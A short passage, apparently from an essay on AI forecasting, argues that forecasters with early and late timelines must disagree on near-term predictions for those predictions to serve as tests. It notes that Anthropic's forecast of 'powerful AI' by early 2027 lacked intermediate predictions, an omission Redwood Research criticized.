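People with early and late dates must also disagree about a short-term prediction for it to be a useful test. They turned out to have similar expectations for benchmark scores in 2025. Lifland and Erdil would probably disagree much more about how long a task AI can finish in ordinary office work, or how many engineers a leading company will still employ in 2028. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 included no such intermediate predictions, so doubters have had to wait for the date itself to test it. Redwood Research criticized this omission, among other things.
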